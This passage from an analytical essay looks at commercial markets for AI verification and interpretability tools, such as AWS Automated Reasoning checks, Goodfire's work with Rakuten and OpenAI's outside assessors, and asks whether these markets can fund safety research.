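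Formal verification has at least one market like this. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a feature called Automated Reasoning checks. It translates a company's written rules, such as a policy on employee leave, into formal logic, then tests a chatbot's answers against them. The customer supplies the specification, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model. The feature proves nothing about the chatbot's network, and it can mistranslate ordinary sentences into logic.

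Interpretability has commercial users too. The online retailer Rakuten has worked with Goodfire, the interpretability company where Nick Cammarata works, on detecting personal information in users' messages. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would evaluate the lab's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside.

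Goodfire's path looks a little like the path Christensen described, since a specialist with customers elsewhere has gained a place inside a leading lab. But the labs were also working on interpretability and did much of the early research themselves, and OpenAI is bringing in Goodfire as an assessor, not losing customers to it. A few examples also can't show how large these markets are, or whether they are growing fast enough to pay for the research that a release gate would need.

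Customers outside the labs seem to want much the same thing as the labs. Amazon's feature checks a chatbot's answers as it produces them, and Rakuten wanted a detector for its users' messages. A business can add either one to a working product without retraining a model or giving anyone a veto over the product's launch. If outside customers mostly pay for tools like these, their money will fund improvements to techniques that already fit, and the more disruptive techniques will need other funding.
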